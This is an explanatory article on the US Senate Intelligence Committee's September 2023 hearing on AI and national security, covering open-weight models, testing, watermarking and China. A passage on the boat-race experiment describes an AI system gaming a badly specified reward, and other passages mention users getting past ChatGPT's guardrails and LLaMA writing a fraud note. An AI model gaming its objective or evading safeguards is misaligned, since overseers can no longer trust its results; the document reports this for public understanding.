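# The Senate Intelligence Committee's hearing on AI and national security, 19 September 2023

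## Why the committee held the hearing and who testified

On 19 September 2023 the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held a public hearing on what artificial intelligence (AI) meant for national security. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chaired it. Three experts from outside government testified: Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta; Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University; and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The hearing ran from 2:32 to 4:48 p.m. in the Hart Senate Office Building. The committee's official transcript, *Open Hearing* (2024, S. Hrg. 118-118), lists fourteen senators as present.

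### The committee and its closed doors

The Senate created the committee in 1976, after an inquiry led by Senator Frank Church exposed abuses by American intelligence agencies. The committee oversees the CIA, the National Security Agency and the rest of the "intelligence community". It also drafts the yearly Intelligence Authorization Act, which sets the agencies' funding and legal powers. In September 2023 it had seventeen regular members, nine from the Democratic-led majority and eight Republicans.

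The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence does most of its work in secret. According to the Lugar Center, a non-profit that tracks congressional oversight, the committee usually meets in closed session twice a week and holds open hearings mainly for confirmations and unclassified testimony on threats. The center counted 91 hearings in 2019–20, of which 85 were closed. The committee's own *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (2025) uses a narrower definition and lists 25 oversight hearings in 2023–24, ten of them open. Those ten included confirmation hearings for three nominees and the two annual sessions on worldwide threats, which left about five for all other subjects. The news site Axios called the AI session "a rare open hearing".

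Warner's opening statement partly explains why AI got one of those places. He said the agencies had worked with large language models and computer vision long before the public had heard of either, but very capable models were now available to everyone, including foreign governments. The people who knew most about such models worked in companies and universities, and much of what they knew was not classified. The committee later reported that it had held several AI hearings, including this one, to find out how AI could help the agencies, what practical and legal obstacles stood in the way, and what adversaries might do with it.

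### Language models, weights and APIs

Public excitement about AI dated from November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. At the hearing, Senator John Cornyn of Texas noted that AI research goes back to 1956 and asked why Congress had only now begun to talk of nothing else. LeCun credited deep learning, a set of techniques that lets engineers train a machine for a task instead of programming it step by step. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained to predict text. Its developers feed it enormous quantities of writing with pieces missing, and it adjusts until it fills the gaps well. A model that can predict the next word can answer questions, write essays and produce computer code. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) admitted that how well this worked had surprised people in the field, including him.

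An AI model stores what it learns in training as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. LeCun told the senators that the code around a model like Meta's was simple and not especially innovative. The weights were the expensive part, and only large companies could afford to produce them at that time.

Companies can let others use a model by releasing its weights or by offering access through an application programming interface (API). Suppose a shipping firm wants to translate its customs forms. It could download the weights of Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023, and run the model on its own computers. It could also retrain the model on old forms to improve its translations. Meta would not see the forms and could not withdraw the model afterwards. The firm could instead use OpenAI's API, sending each form over the internet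 and receiving the translation back. OpenAI keeps the weights, can monitor what its customers do, and can refuse to serve them.

The difference already mattered for China. Ding said at the hearing that Chinese developers could not use ChatGPT because OpenAI controlled access to it. But the Chinese company Alibaba had installed Llama 2 and was offering it to cloud customers outside China, as LeCun confirmed when Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma asked about it.

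An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Most people at the hearing said "open source", a term that strictly also covers the code and the licence terms. Meta had moved towards open release in stages. In February 2023 it offered the first LLaMA to vetted researchers for non-commercial use, but the model leaked online in March, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. In July Meta released Llama 2 to businesses as well as researchers.

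### Washington in the summer of 2023

Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the Biden administration was relying on voluntary commitments from companies. On 21 July the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to measures on security and transparency, mostly for their most advanced models. The administration's measures on China were mandatory. The Commerce Department had restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and in August 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on American investment in Chinese technology, including AI.

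Warner had been pressing the companies since the spring. On 26 April he wrote to the heads of ten of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The letter, which the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner published in *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (2023), contained sixteen questions, with answers due in a month. He asked how the companies limited outsiders' access to their models, how they monitored for misuse and whether independent testers examined their systems. He also named weaknesses that ordinary software does not have. An attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from ("data poisoning"), or craft an input that makes a finished model err. He wrote that industry promises would not be enough and that some regulation was necessary.

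Warner welcomed the July commitments, but he complained that the companies seemed unwilling to extend them to less capable models or to those they had released as open source. He made the complaint in a letter to Biden on 24 July, included in the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023). He argued that weaker models in wide use could produce the most frequent cases of abuse. Warner also wrote that leading developers had confided that they would not know how best to report suspicious activity, such as an intrusion into their networks or a foreign group using their tools to write malware. Because of those conversations, the committee had added a provision to its draft authorization act in June directing the President to set up a strategy for working with AI companies, their commercial users and independent researchers on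 security risks.

On 16 August Warner wrote to thirteen companies. He asked the seven signatories to extend their commitments to less capable models and to guard against abuses including fake intimate images, real-time facial recognition, and help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical agents. The other six, which had not publicly joined the commitments, were Apple, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Databricks, Scale AI and Stability AI. He asked them what they planned to do instead, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023). The letters were requests, and no company faced a penalty for ignoring them.

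In his last letter before the hearing, on 14 September, Warner urged President Biden to address the government's shortage of skills by recruiting a dedicated group of AI specialists into federal service (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner Calls on President Biden to Launch Initiative to Boost Federal AI*, 2023). He based the proposal on 18F and the US Digital Service, two teams that had brought engineers and designers into government to repair its technology.

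Six days before the hearing, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a closed-door event on AI. According to The Hill's *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks of AI, need for 'safeguards'* (2023), more than 60 senators attended, along with a panel of 22 that included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Each guest had three minutes to speak, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand. There was little agreement on what that role should be. Zuckerberg raised the choice between closed and open-source models, which later took up much of the committee's hearing. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech", and other senators objected that executives ought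 to testify in public.

Schumer's event was the first of nine forums that autumn. The four senators who organised them, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, meant the forums to complement hearings in the regular committees. Two of the four, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, also sat on the Intelligence Committee and questioned the witnesses on 19 September.

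### The three witnesses

LeCun was the only one of the three who built AI systems. In the late 1980s, at AT&T's Bell Labs, he began work on convolutional neural networks, a method of image recognition that later became standard in driver assistance and medical imaging. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He had taught at New York University since 2003 and joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013 to found its AI research laboratory.

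LeCun wrote in his testimony that his job did not involve developing products or policies, but he appeared as a Meta executive. His written statement uses "we" for the company's positions, and when Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed him on open source, he described his answer as both his personal view and Meta's policy. Meta later answered the committee's written follow-up questions in its own name. A law against releasing model weights would have directly hurt the company, which had just given away Llama 2 and hoped that other developers would build on its models. LeCun had argued for open research for years, and Meta's interest does not make his technical judgements wrong, but the openness he defended was also his employer's business strategy.

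Ding, an assistant professor, was known for *ChinAI*, a newsletter on AI in China. He had earlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He had no product to defend, but he had argued in his own research that China was better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy.

Jensen was a senior fellow at CSIS and a professor at the Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting, and had served in uniform for twenty years. He ran crisis simulations for officials and congressional staff, and had been a senior staff member of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to rethink American cyber defence. He told the committee that any gain the agencies made from AI would depend on trained people, workable bureaucracy and usable data. He was recommending more of the kind of work he did himself, teaching officers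 and designing exercises.

The panel included no serving intelligence officials and nobody from OpenAI or Google. The senators therefore heard about closed models from two academics and someone from a competing company, and about the intelligence agencies' needs from a witness who trained military officers.

### Warner's agenda

Warner opened by saying that publishing the weights and code of highly capable models was "a boost to foreign governments, just as it is to startups". He expected those governments to take tools that American companies had developed and released, and use them for military and intelligence purposes. He wanted to hear from Ding in particular how far China's laboratories had got.

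His next concern was how American agencies could keep their advantage. He asked the witnesses what organisational, contracting and technical barriers kept the agencies from adopting the new tools, and asked them to be frank about where the tools fell short. Even the best language models "hallucinate", meaning they produce false statements as fluently as true ones. In intelligence work, such errors can mislead policymakers or intrude on an American's privacy.

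Warner saw both benefits and dangers for cybersecurity, since a model that helps a programmer find mistakes in code can also help an intruder find them. Countries that had been second-tier cyber powers might now catch up. His last concern was disinformation. Realistic fake images, audio and video would make it harder for Americans to agree on basic facts, and he feared for trust in financial markets and public health as well as in elections.

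He compared all this with social media, where Congress had failed to deal with the risks. "We can't repeat that here," he said. The committee itself had begun investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, including the use of social networks, in 2017, when the Republican Richard Burr was chairman and Warner was the senior Democrat. Warner had since introduced bills on online political advertising and on the platforms' legal liability, but Congress had passed neither.

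The comparison with social media combines two failures that need different remedies. Warner spoke of a failure to foresee what could go wrong with social networks, which is a reason to test AI systems before release and to listen to experts. But Congress still had not legislated years after the dangers became plain, and expert testimony would not have fixed that. Near the end of the hearing, Warner conceded to LeCun that on social media "Congress has done nothing", even though companies had said they were willing to accept rules.

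Senator Marco Rubio of Florida, the Republican vice-chairman, arrived late from a telephone call and spoke after the witnesses had read their statements. He did not see how anyone could hold the technology back, and he asked how a country could regulate something that crosses borders and it does not monopolise. He was most troubled by the possibility of a war against an enemy with an "AI general". He said that limits on American use of AI might be morally right but still leave the United States too slow against an opponent who had not accepted any limits.

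## Open models: LeCun's case and the dispute over safeguards

Rubio doubted that anyone could hold AI back, and LeCun thought that nobody should try to, at least with the basic technology. In his written testimony, LeCun called safety and access the two defining issues for AI and proposed open release as a first step in addressing both. Warner and Ding accepted much of what he said about access but were less sure that openness would make AI safe.

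### LeCun's argument

LeCun began by comparing AI to the internet. According to the official record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he told Warner to think of existing models as basic infrastructure. A language model is of little use until someone adapts it to a particular job, as a shipping firm might adapt one to its customs forms. LeCun said the internet's software was commercial at first, but open-source versions won because they were more secure and easier to customise. Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy and change, now helps run the internet. He expected AI to develop the same way, with commercial products, some of them closed, built on open models. Companies could then share a standard instead of each training much the same model, and researchers and small firms could use tools they could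 not build themselves.

He also thought openness made models safer, because more people could look for weaknesses and report them. He said Meta had been getting constant feedback from outside developers since it released Llama 2.

LeCun's remaining argument was about power. He predicted that in a decade or two, though he warned that the number might be wrong, everyone would deal with the digital world through an AI assistant. These assistants would become the store of all human knowledge and would need to speak every language and know every culture. He did not think one company could build such a system or should own it. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he said. He wanted people all over the world to contribute, as they do to Wikipedia.

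Ossoff said he was not sure what LeCun was proposing and asked whether the law should require developers to use open-source principles. LeCun answered that openness should certainly not be mandatory, but should not be "regulated out of existence" either. He had said in his opening statement that not every model can or should be open. He never said which models should stay closed or who should decide, and most of the disagreement at the hearing was about those models.

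The comparison with internet software is weaker on safety than on access. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, a programmer can read the code, correct the faulty lines and release the fix, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Repairing a model usually means more training, and people who already have the old weights can ignore the new ones. Someone who discovers how to make a model misbehave may also exploit the discovery instead of reporting it. Outside testers therefore help a developer improve its next model, but they do much less about the copies already in circulation. LeCun's argument about ownership would stand even if open models turned out to be somewhat less safe than closed ones.

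### Elections, markets and watermarks

Warner had warned LeCun that he was "going to come at" him. Talk of democratising access reminded Warner of social media companies in the late 1990s, which had promised access first and guardrails later but, in his view, never delivered the guardrails. He thought the AI tools already on the market most immediately threatened trust in elections and public markets.

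Warner returned to the markets near the end because he felt Congress had spent far less time on them than on elections. Securities law already forbids deception and stock manipulation, but fraudsters had previously needed to cheat people one at a time, and AI removed nearly all limits on the volume of fraud. Warner mentioned deepfakes, misrepresented products and false filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. He compared the problem to poison gas, which the world punishes more severely than bullets even though both kill. He asked whether market manipulation with AI needed a new law, a lower standard of proof or a heavier penalty.

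Ding took a position between the two men. He agreed that open source helps technology spread, and he saw the case for it in shared foundations such as internet address protocols. He was less convinced that it was the best way to reduce harm from specific, powerful models. For those he preferred API access, as with ChatGPT, because researchers could still experiment while the company, and potentially the government, enforced rules on use.

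An API lets the company control access to its model, which is the concentration of control that LeCun feared. How well an API prevents misuse also depends on the company's protections. Warner observed that users had got past ChatGPT's guardrails with very little effort. He saw this as an argument for open models, since more friendly hackers could test them, but he had not decided between open and closed models.

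LeCun responded to fears about manipulation by citing Meta's experience. He conceded that social media companies had failed to predict some side effects of their products, but said they had found a countermeasure for each kind of attack, including election interference, child sexual abuse material and deepfakes. These countermeasures all relied heavily on AI, he said, which in five years had enormously improved the removal of terrorist propaganda and similar material. He added that people with good intentions were more numerous, better educated and better funded than people with bad ones.

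He gave no figures for any of this. His examples also come from a company that controls its own platform and can delete what it finds there. That fits his view, for which he cited the Princeton researcher Arvind Narayanan, that the main problem with misinformation is its spread rather than its creation. If he is right, restricting models would achieve little, and the platforms should be responsible for dealing with misinformation. But a fake announcement can move a share price before anyone takes it down, so removal does less to protect the investors Warner was concerned about than it does to protect voters.

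Jensen considered deliberate deception a simple legal matter and thought the people responsible should be prosecuted and jailed. Ding suggested that Congress might worry less about AI and more about having a press strong enough to check false stories, whether a person or an AI produced them.

Senator Angus King of Maine wanted consumers to know when an image was AI-generated, and asked whether companies could watermark such images. LeCun said they could, since the software that makes an image, video or recording can add a visible or hidden mark that a computer later detects. But the whole industry would have to adopt one standard. Warner agreed that seven, eight or ten competing standards might not be enough. Text was much harder to watermark. Researchers had tried to hide a signal in how often certain words appear, but LeCun called the results "very far from perfect". He would hold whoever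 posts a text responsible for it.

LeCun also admitted that a watermark helps only if people use products that follow the standard. Open models make this difficult, because someone who runs an image generator on their own computer can remove the step that adds the mark. Lankford pointed out that the United Arab Emirates had also released an open model, and that Congress could not require the Emiratis to watermark anything.

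Warner followed up on his question about penalties in December 2023, when he and Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. The bill would have tripled penalties for breaking securities law with manipulated media, but that Congress did not pass it.

### How Meta vetted LLaMA and Llama 2

Senator Heinrich asked whether Meta's safety team, or any developer's, could tell if releasing a system was a good idea. LeCun answered that Meta had restricted the first LLaMA to vetted researchers to learn what people might do with the model. He said Meta was also reassured by three years of earlier open language models, which in his view had not caused the harm people feared.

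LeCun did not mention that LLaMA had leaked, and no senator on the committee asked him about it. On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), had already written to Zuckerberg about the leak. The full model had appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, within days of its announcement. The senators wrote that Meta should have expected this and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk beforehand. They also noted that Meta called the episode a leak, while LeCun had said that open models were key to the company's commercial success.

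The two senators compared LLaMA's behaviour with ChatGPT's. When asked to write a note from someone posing as a son who needed money to get out of trouble, a common form of fraud, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. LLaMA also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The senators' examples of actual misuse were milder. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had withdrawn a chatbot built on it after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators' examples of serious harm involved other models. People had used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make pornographic fakes of real people, and criminals had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for help with malware and phishing. On the evidence of mid-2023, LeCun had a fair case that open language models had done little damage, though the same could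 not be said of open image models.

Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that openness helps outsiders find flaws and keeps a few companies from dominating the field. They asked Zuckerberg whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API instead of the weights. This was a good question because vetting controlled who first received LLaMA's weights but not what those people did with them, and one careless or dissenting recipient was enough to make the model public.

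Some researchers thought the senators' concern was misplaced. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that releasing LLaMA was not an unacceptable risk. He accepted that people could use it for spam or disinformation, but it was much smaller than the best closed models. The largest LLaMA had about 65 billion parameters, or weights, and he put the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at roughly 175 to 512 billion. The Emirati model Falcon was better than LLaMA, so withholding LLaMA would have changed little. Manning thought it was often better to regulate the uses of a technology than its availability. His reasoning was sound for a model well behind the leaders, but it becomes less reassuring as open models approach them.

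LeCun said Meta followed a more thorough procedure for Llama 2. The company removed the most toxic material from the training data. A group separate from the model's designers then spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model, or trying to make it produce dangerous output. Meta also gave the model to friendly hackers at the DEF CON security conference, fixed the problems testers found, and offered rewards to anyone who reported further weaknesses.

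Much of this happened after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, too late to affect the decision to publish. DEF CON, for example, took place in August. The red team was independent of the designers but worked for Meta, so the company chose the tests, graded them and decided what counted as a pass.

### The boat race and outside testing

Warner put that objection to LeCun by imagining a test of whether the early Facebook brought people together. Facebook would have passed, he said, but nobody would have thought to test for damage to users' mental health or for Russian bots. He asked all three witnesses whether the public should trust vendors alone to test their models.

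Warner had just heard a story from Ding that seemed to support his point. Ding said programmers had trained an AI system to steer a boat around a course as fast as possible but had specified its reward badly, so the system learned that it could score the most points by crashing immediately. Warner retold this as a story about a boat that was supposed to destroy enemies and decided to ram them, and he compared it to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. After his staff spoke to him, he corrected himself, saying that it was a race but that crashing was still the way to score.

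Neither version matches the experiment. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a system trained to play the video game CoastRunners through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and repeats those that earn a reward. Human players understand that they should finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for getting around the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it earned nothing for crashing. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

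The real experiment supports Warner's argument better than the version he described, in which the boat crashed at the start and had obviously failed. A tester who looked only at the points would have judged the real CoastRunners system a success, because points were the wrong measure. A company can make the same mistake with a safety test, and an outsider with different assumptions may catch it. However, OpenAI found and published this fault itself.

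LeCun pointed out that regulation already covers AI in products such as driver assistance and medical imaging, where makers cannot just ask to be trusted. Warner took him to mean that companies should still make the decisions about the underlying models. Ding did not think vendors should be the only safeguard, and added that accidents happen even when everyone means well. He recommended an idea from Toby Shevlane, a former colleague who had moved to the AI company DeepMind. Laboratories would let outside researchers study checkpoints, copies of a model saved at earlier stages of training, to see how its abilities and behaviour develop. A company could do this without publishing the model's weights, so the proposal offers some of the outside scrutiny LeCun valued while leaving the company in control of the model.

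Jensen suggested a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before they are sold. Companies would have to report certain facts about their models, and inspectors would certify the models. He disliked creating new bureaucracies and thought an existing body, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology, might take on the role. Working out the details would take a generation. Open weights would complicate such a scheme, because a certificate would describe the model as released, and any user could alter the model afterwards.

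Warner expected that defining AI would be a problem. If every "AI" tool needed testing, inspectors would have to test many ordinary programs labeled "AI" for marketing. Cornyn asked why Congress should regulate AI at all when it already regulated the industries that use it. Ding agreed that sector-specific rules were a good start, but he found it hard to place language models in any one sector. King asked the witnesses to go home and write down four problems that Congress should address, because he did not see how to draft a law without knowing its purpose.

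### What governments have decided

The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, invited comments on open-weight models in early 2024. Meta (2024) argued in its March comment that open models gave developers foundations that would otherwise cost too much, and reported that US government departments were building tools on Llama 2. In July 2024 the NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being, and recommended that the government watch for evidence of danger. A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models. Federal policy under both Biden and Trump has ended up close to LeCun's position on this point.

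Congress took no comparable action on Warner's question about testing. By June 2025 it had passed some narrower provisions on AI but no law giving the government broad authority to regulate it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). State legislatures, starting with California's in 2025, have since required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

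The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of the usual obligations, unless they pose "systemic risk" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The most capable models fall into that category. European law therefore draws the line that LeCun did not, although it imposes duties on powerful open models and does not forbid them.

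### Meta's release policy after the hearing

Meta became less certain about open source. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would stay with it. In July 2025 he wrote that "superintelligence", AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. LeCun had told the senators almost the reverse, that assistants smarter than their users were the systems that most needed to be open. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start his own company.

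In April 2026 Meta released its new model Muse Spark without the weights. Four months later it returned to open release with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), Meta attached a permissive licence and promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested a commercial reason for the return to open release. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and openness set the company apart from rivals that keep their best systems closed.

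Zuckerberg defended the policy in a 6,500-word essay that revived LeCun's argument about power. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others raised. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, was one of the essay's critics. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path led to human "replacement and disempowerment", and called on governments to pause advanced AI development. Aguirre is less concerned about who owns such systems than about whether anybody can control them, and in his view wide distribution does not solve that problem.

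In the essay, Zuckerberg also touched on Warner's earlier question. He promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them, Axios reported. This puts a check on the engineers, but Meta designed it and no law requires it. Zuckerberg opposed any policy that would delay American releases, even by a month, which would rule out most versions of Jensen's FDA-style oversight.

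On 2 September 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, then its most capable model. Constantin reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3.

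## How far China was behind, and whether openness helps it

The importance of Meta's choices about model weights to national security depended partly on China's own abilities. If Chinese laboratories could already build something as good as Llama 2, withholding it would deny them little. Warner had asked Ding how capable they were. Ding replied that the committee, like most people who assess China, was paying too much attention to inventions and too little to their use.

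### Innovation and diffusion

In his written statement, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's innovation capacity from its diffusion capacity. Innovation capacity is the ability to produce breakthroughs before anyone else. Diffusion capacity is the ability to spread new technology, including foreign technology, through ordinary businesses. He wrote that a country that invents well but adopts slowly has a "diffusion deficit".

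Ding considered AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. Such technologies can raise productivity in most sectors, but only after those sectors adopt them, which usually takes decades. In his account, the United States became the leading economic power in the late nineteenth century because it was better than its rivals at adopting electricity and interchangeable parts on a large scale. Military and diplomatic influence followed. A country can also grow by using ideas from abroad, and Ding cited an estimate that these accounted for 93 percent of productivity gains in high-income countries. He accepted that countries good at inventing technologies are often good at adopting them too, since inventors have a head start in using their inventions, but he thought China was weaker at adopting than at inventing.

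Ding cited as a precedent a 1969 report in which the CIA concluded that the American technological lead over the Soviet Union was growing, because the United States had better ways of spreading new technology. The dominant view at the time was that the Soviet Union was close to overtaking the United States. Ding told the senators that history had proved the CIA right.

The Soviet example is a good reason to look at adoption, but it is one case, and Ding chose it knowing how it ended. It is also only loosely comparable to China. Ding listed openness to trade among the things that help a country absorb technology, and China in 2023 traded far more with the world than the Soviet Union ever did.

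### Ding's numbers

Ding's main evidence came from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, the World Intellectual Property Organization's ranking of countries. He sorted its indicators into two groups, innovation and diffusion, and averaged each country's ranks within each group. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The diffusion group included links between businesses and universities. He added several other comparisons, and in the ranked ones a lower number is better.

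| Measure | Data from | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank, diffusion | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Universities meeting a baseline for AI education | 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |
| Cloud computing adoption by firms | 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |
| Rank for access to and use of digital technology | 2017 | 83rd | 16th |

China ranked 1.9 places below the United States on innovation and 20.3 places below it on diffusion. Both countries ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, the United States by 15 places and China by 33.4.

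All the data was from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT's release. The averages depend on Ding's judgment about how to sort the indicators. Ranks also don't show the size of a gap, because a country can rank many places below another with only a slightly lower score.

Ding's count of universities measures research, but his argument was about average engineers who can adapt existing models. A university met his standard if it employed at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. That is a low bar, and a difference of 130 universities is striking, but a university could train average engineers without publishing anything at a major conference.

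Still, China lagged on all his measures, and some of the gaps were large. He also reported that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and factory software, though he conceded that China had spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very successfully. China probably had a diffusion deficit around 2020, but the figures could not show how quickly it might close.

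Ding wrote that his argument concerned economic growth and had less bearing on military power, where analysts might be right to put innovation first. He added that armed forces can also be slow to spread a new system through their own units. Rubio said during questioning that a government does not need a state-of-the-art model to use AI in its own decisions. If he was right, a Chinese intelligence service could make good use of a downloaded model even if Chinese factories were slow to adopt AI.

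### "Years, not months"

Ding thought China was behind in innovation as well when it came to language models. He quoted an article he had written for *Foreign Affairs* with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, which put China "years, not months" behind its competitors. At the hearing he said ChatGPT did better than Chinese models even on questions in Chinese.

He gave several reasons. Chinese laboratories relied on Western ones to open new lines of research, censorship constrained them, and good Chinese text for training was relatively scarce. The laboratories also depended on foreign chips. Ding and Xiao had found 17 Chinese language models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese-made ones. American export controls therefore hit a real weakness, although Chinese groups could still legally rent advanced chips from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

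Ding's first recommendation was to "keep calm and avoid overhyping China's AI capabilities". He expected the American lead to last and rejected the claim that regulating AI at home would let China race ahead. He also wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it until 1995, and to spend more on community colleges and on centres that help small businesses adopt AI.

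Ossoff asked whether the aim should be the fastest rate of diffusion or the best one. Ding said the two could differ, because the public may turn against an unsafe technology that spreads quickly. In his view, sensible rules could therefore slow adoption at first but increase it in the long run.

### Leaks, rockets and satellites

LeCun liked Ding's argument and used it to defend open models. He said that the United States was extremely good at taking up new ideas because information moved so quickly in places like Silicon Valley, and that intellectually isolated countries did not benefit in the same way. Open release would therefore help the United States more than its rivals.

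Published weights are available in China as soon as they are available in the United States. Any American advantage has to come from what people do after downloading them, so LeCun's case depended on China remaining slow to adopt the technology. Warner accepted that the Chinese state had been bad at spreading technology, but he thought its military and intelligence services could still learn from released models. Ding called this a tough debate and, answering Warner, recommended API access for powerful models.

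Lankford was more worried about research partnerships. American companies had laboratories in China, such as Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, and some Chinese organisations did joint research in the United States. Ding described two policies. Under "Fortress America", the United States would try to stop any technological secret from reaching China. Under "run faster", it would accept some leaks, betting that contact with researchers and markets abroad would speed up American companies more than the leaks helped China. He said openness would always favour the United States in the long run.

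"Based on what?" Lankford asked. Ding replied that the United States had once controlled satellite exports tightly, but relaxed the rules after realising that Chinese companies were buying parts from European suppliers. Lankford objected that satellites were already a developed technology, while researchers were still inventing AI. A partner in the laboratory, he said, would learn of each advance almost immediately. He added that the United States had worked with Russia on the Space Station, but would not have worked with the Soviet Union in the earliest days of rocketry.

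Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, drew the opposite lesson from space. He said a "complete lack of export controls" and careless protection of intellectual property had let China become a near-peer there without paying what the United States had paid.

Bennet was wrong that there were no controls on satellites, because from 1999 the United States regulated exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons. It loosened the rules in 2014 but kept the ban on exports to China, so the change Ding described was not a test of openness towards China. China's space programme grew both before and after that change.

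Lankford's distinction between finished and unfinished technology is more useful. Rivals may be able to match a finished product, such as a released model, by other means. A joint laboratory can reveal unpublished methods, including some that never appear in a released model.

When Lankford raised Alibaba's hosting of Llama 2, LeCun replied that Meta did not operate in China. He said Alibaba's service was outside the country but ended his answer with "I don't know", according to the committee's transcript. Reuters had reported in July 2023 that Alibaba was also inviting business customers inside China to build on the model, so Meta's absence did not keep Llama 2 out of the Chinese market.

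### American money in Chinese AI

Cornyn said that American investors had provided roughly $40 billion, or 37 percent of the capital, that Chinese AI companies raised from 2015 to 2021. His source was CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but he misread its figure. CSET found 401 deals that included at least one American investor. They were worth $40.2 billion in total, including any money from Chinese and other investors, and CSET did not know how much of that total was American. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million deal, the whole $100 million would count. Cornyn's number is therefore an upper limit for the deals in the study.

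The study raised concerns about more than money. About 91 percent of the deals with American investors came at the venture capital stage, when investors may also supply advice, contacts and a well-known name. Ding supported rules that would make such investment more visible, but he doubted that all of it harmed the United States. He said some of the profits of Chinese companies with foreign shareholders came back to the American economy.

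Cornyn and Senator Bob Casey of Pennsylvania had proposed that investors report certain deals. The Senate accepted the proposal in 2023, but Congress left it out of that year's final defence act. The Treasury went further under an executive order that Biden had signed in August 2023. Since January 2025 its rule has banned some investments in Chinese AI, including systems intended for military use, and required investors to report others. Congress enacted a broader programme in December 2025 and gave the Treasury 450 days to write the regulations. Washington has tightened controls on investment but has not restricted the release of open weights.

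### Llama, DeepSeek and the narrowing gap

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese military, including its Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool intended for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use and that a single outdated model hardly mattered given China's own investment in AI. The researchers did not say whether ChatBIT had been put into service.

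Warner had predicted this kind of use, and Meta's terms did not prevent it. But the case does not show that the Chinese military gained anything it could not have got elsewhere, and within three months it had a much better domestic alternative.

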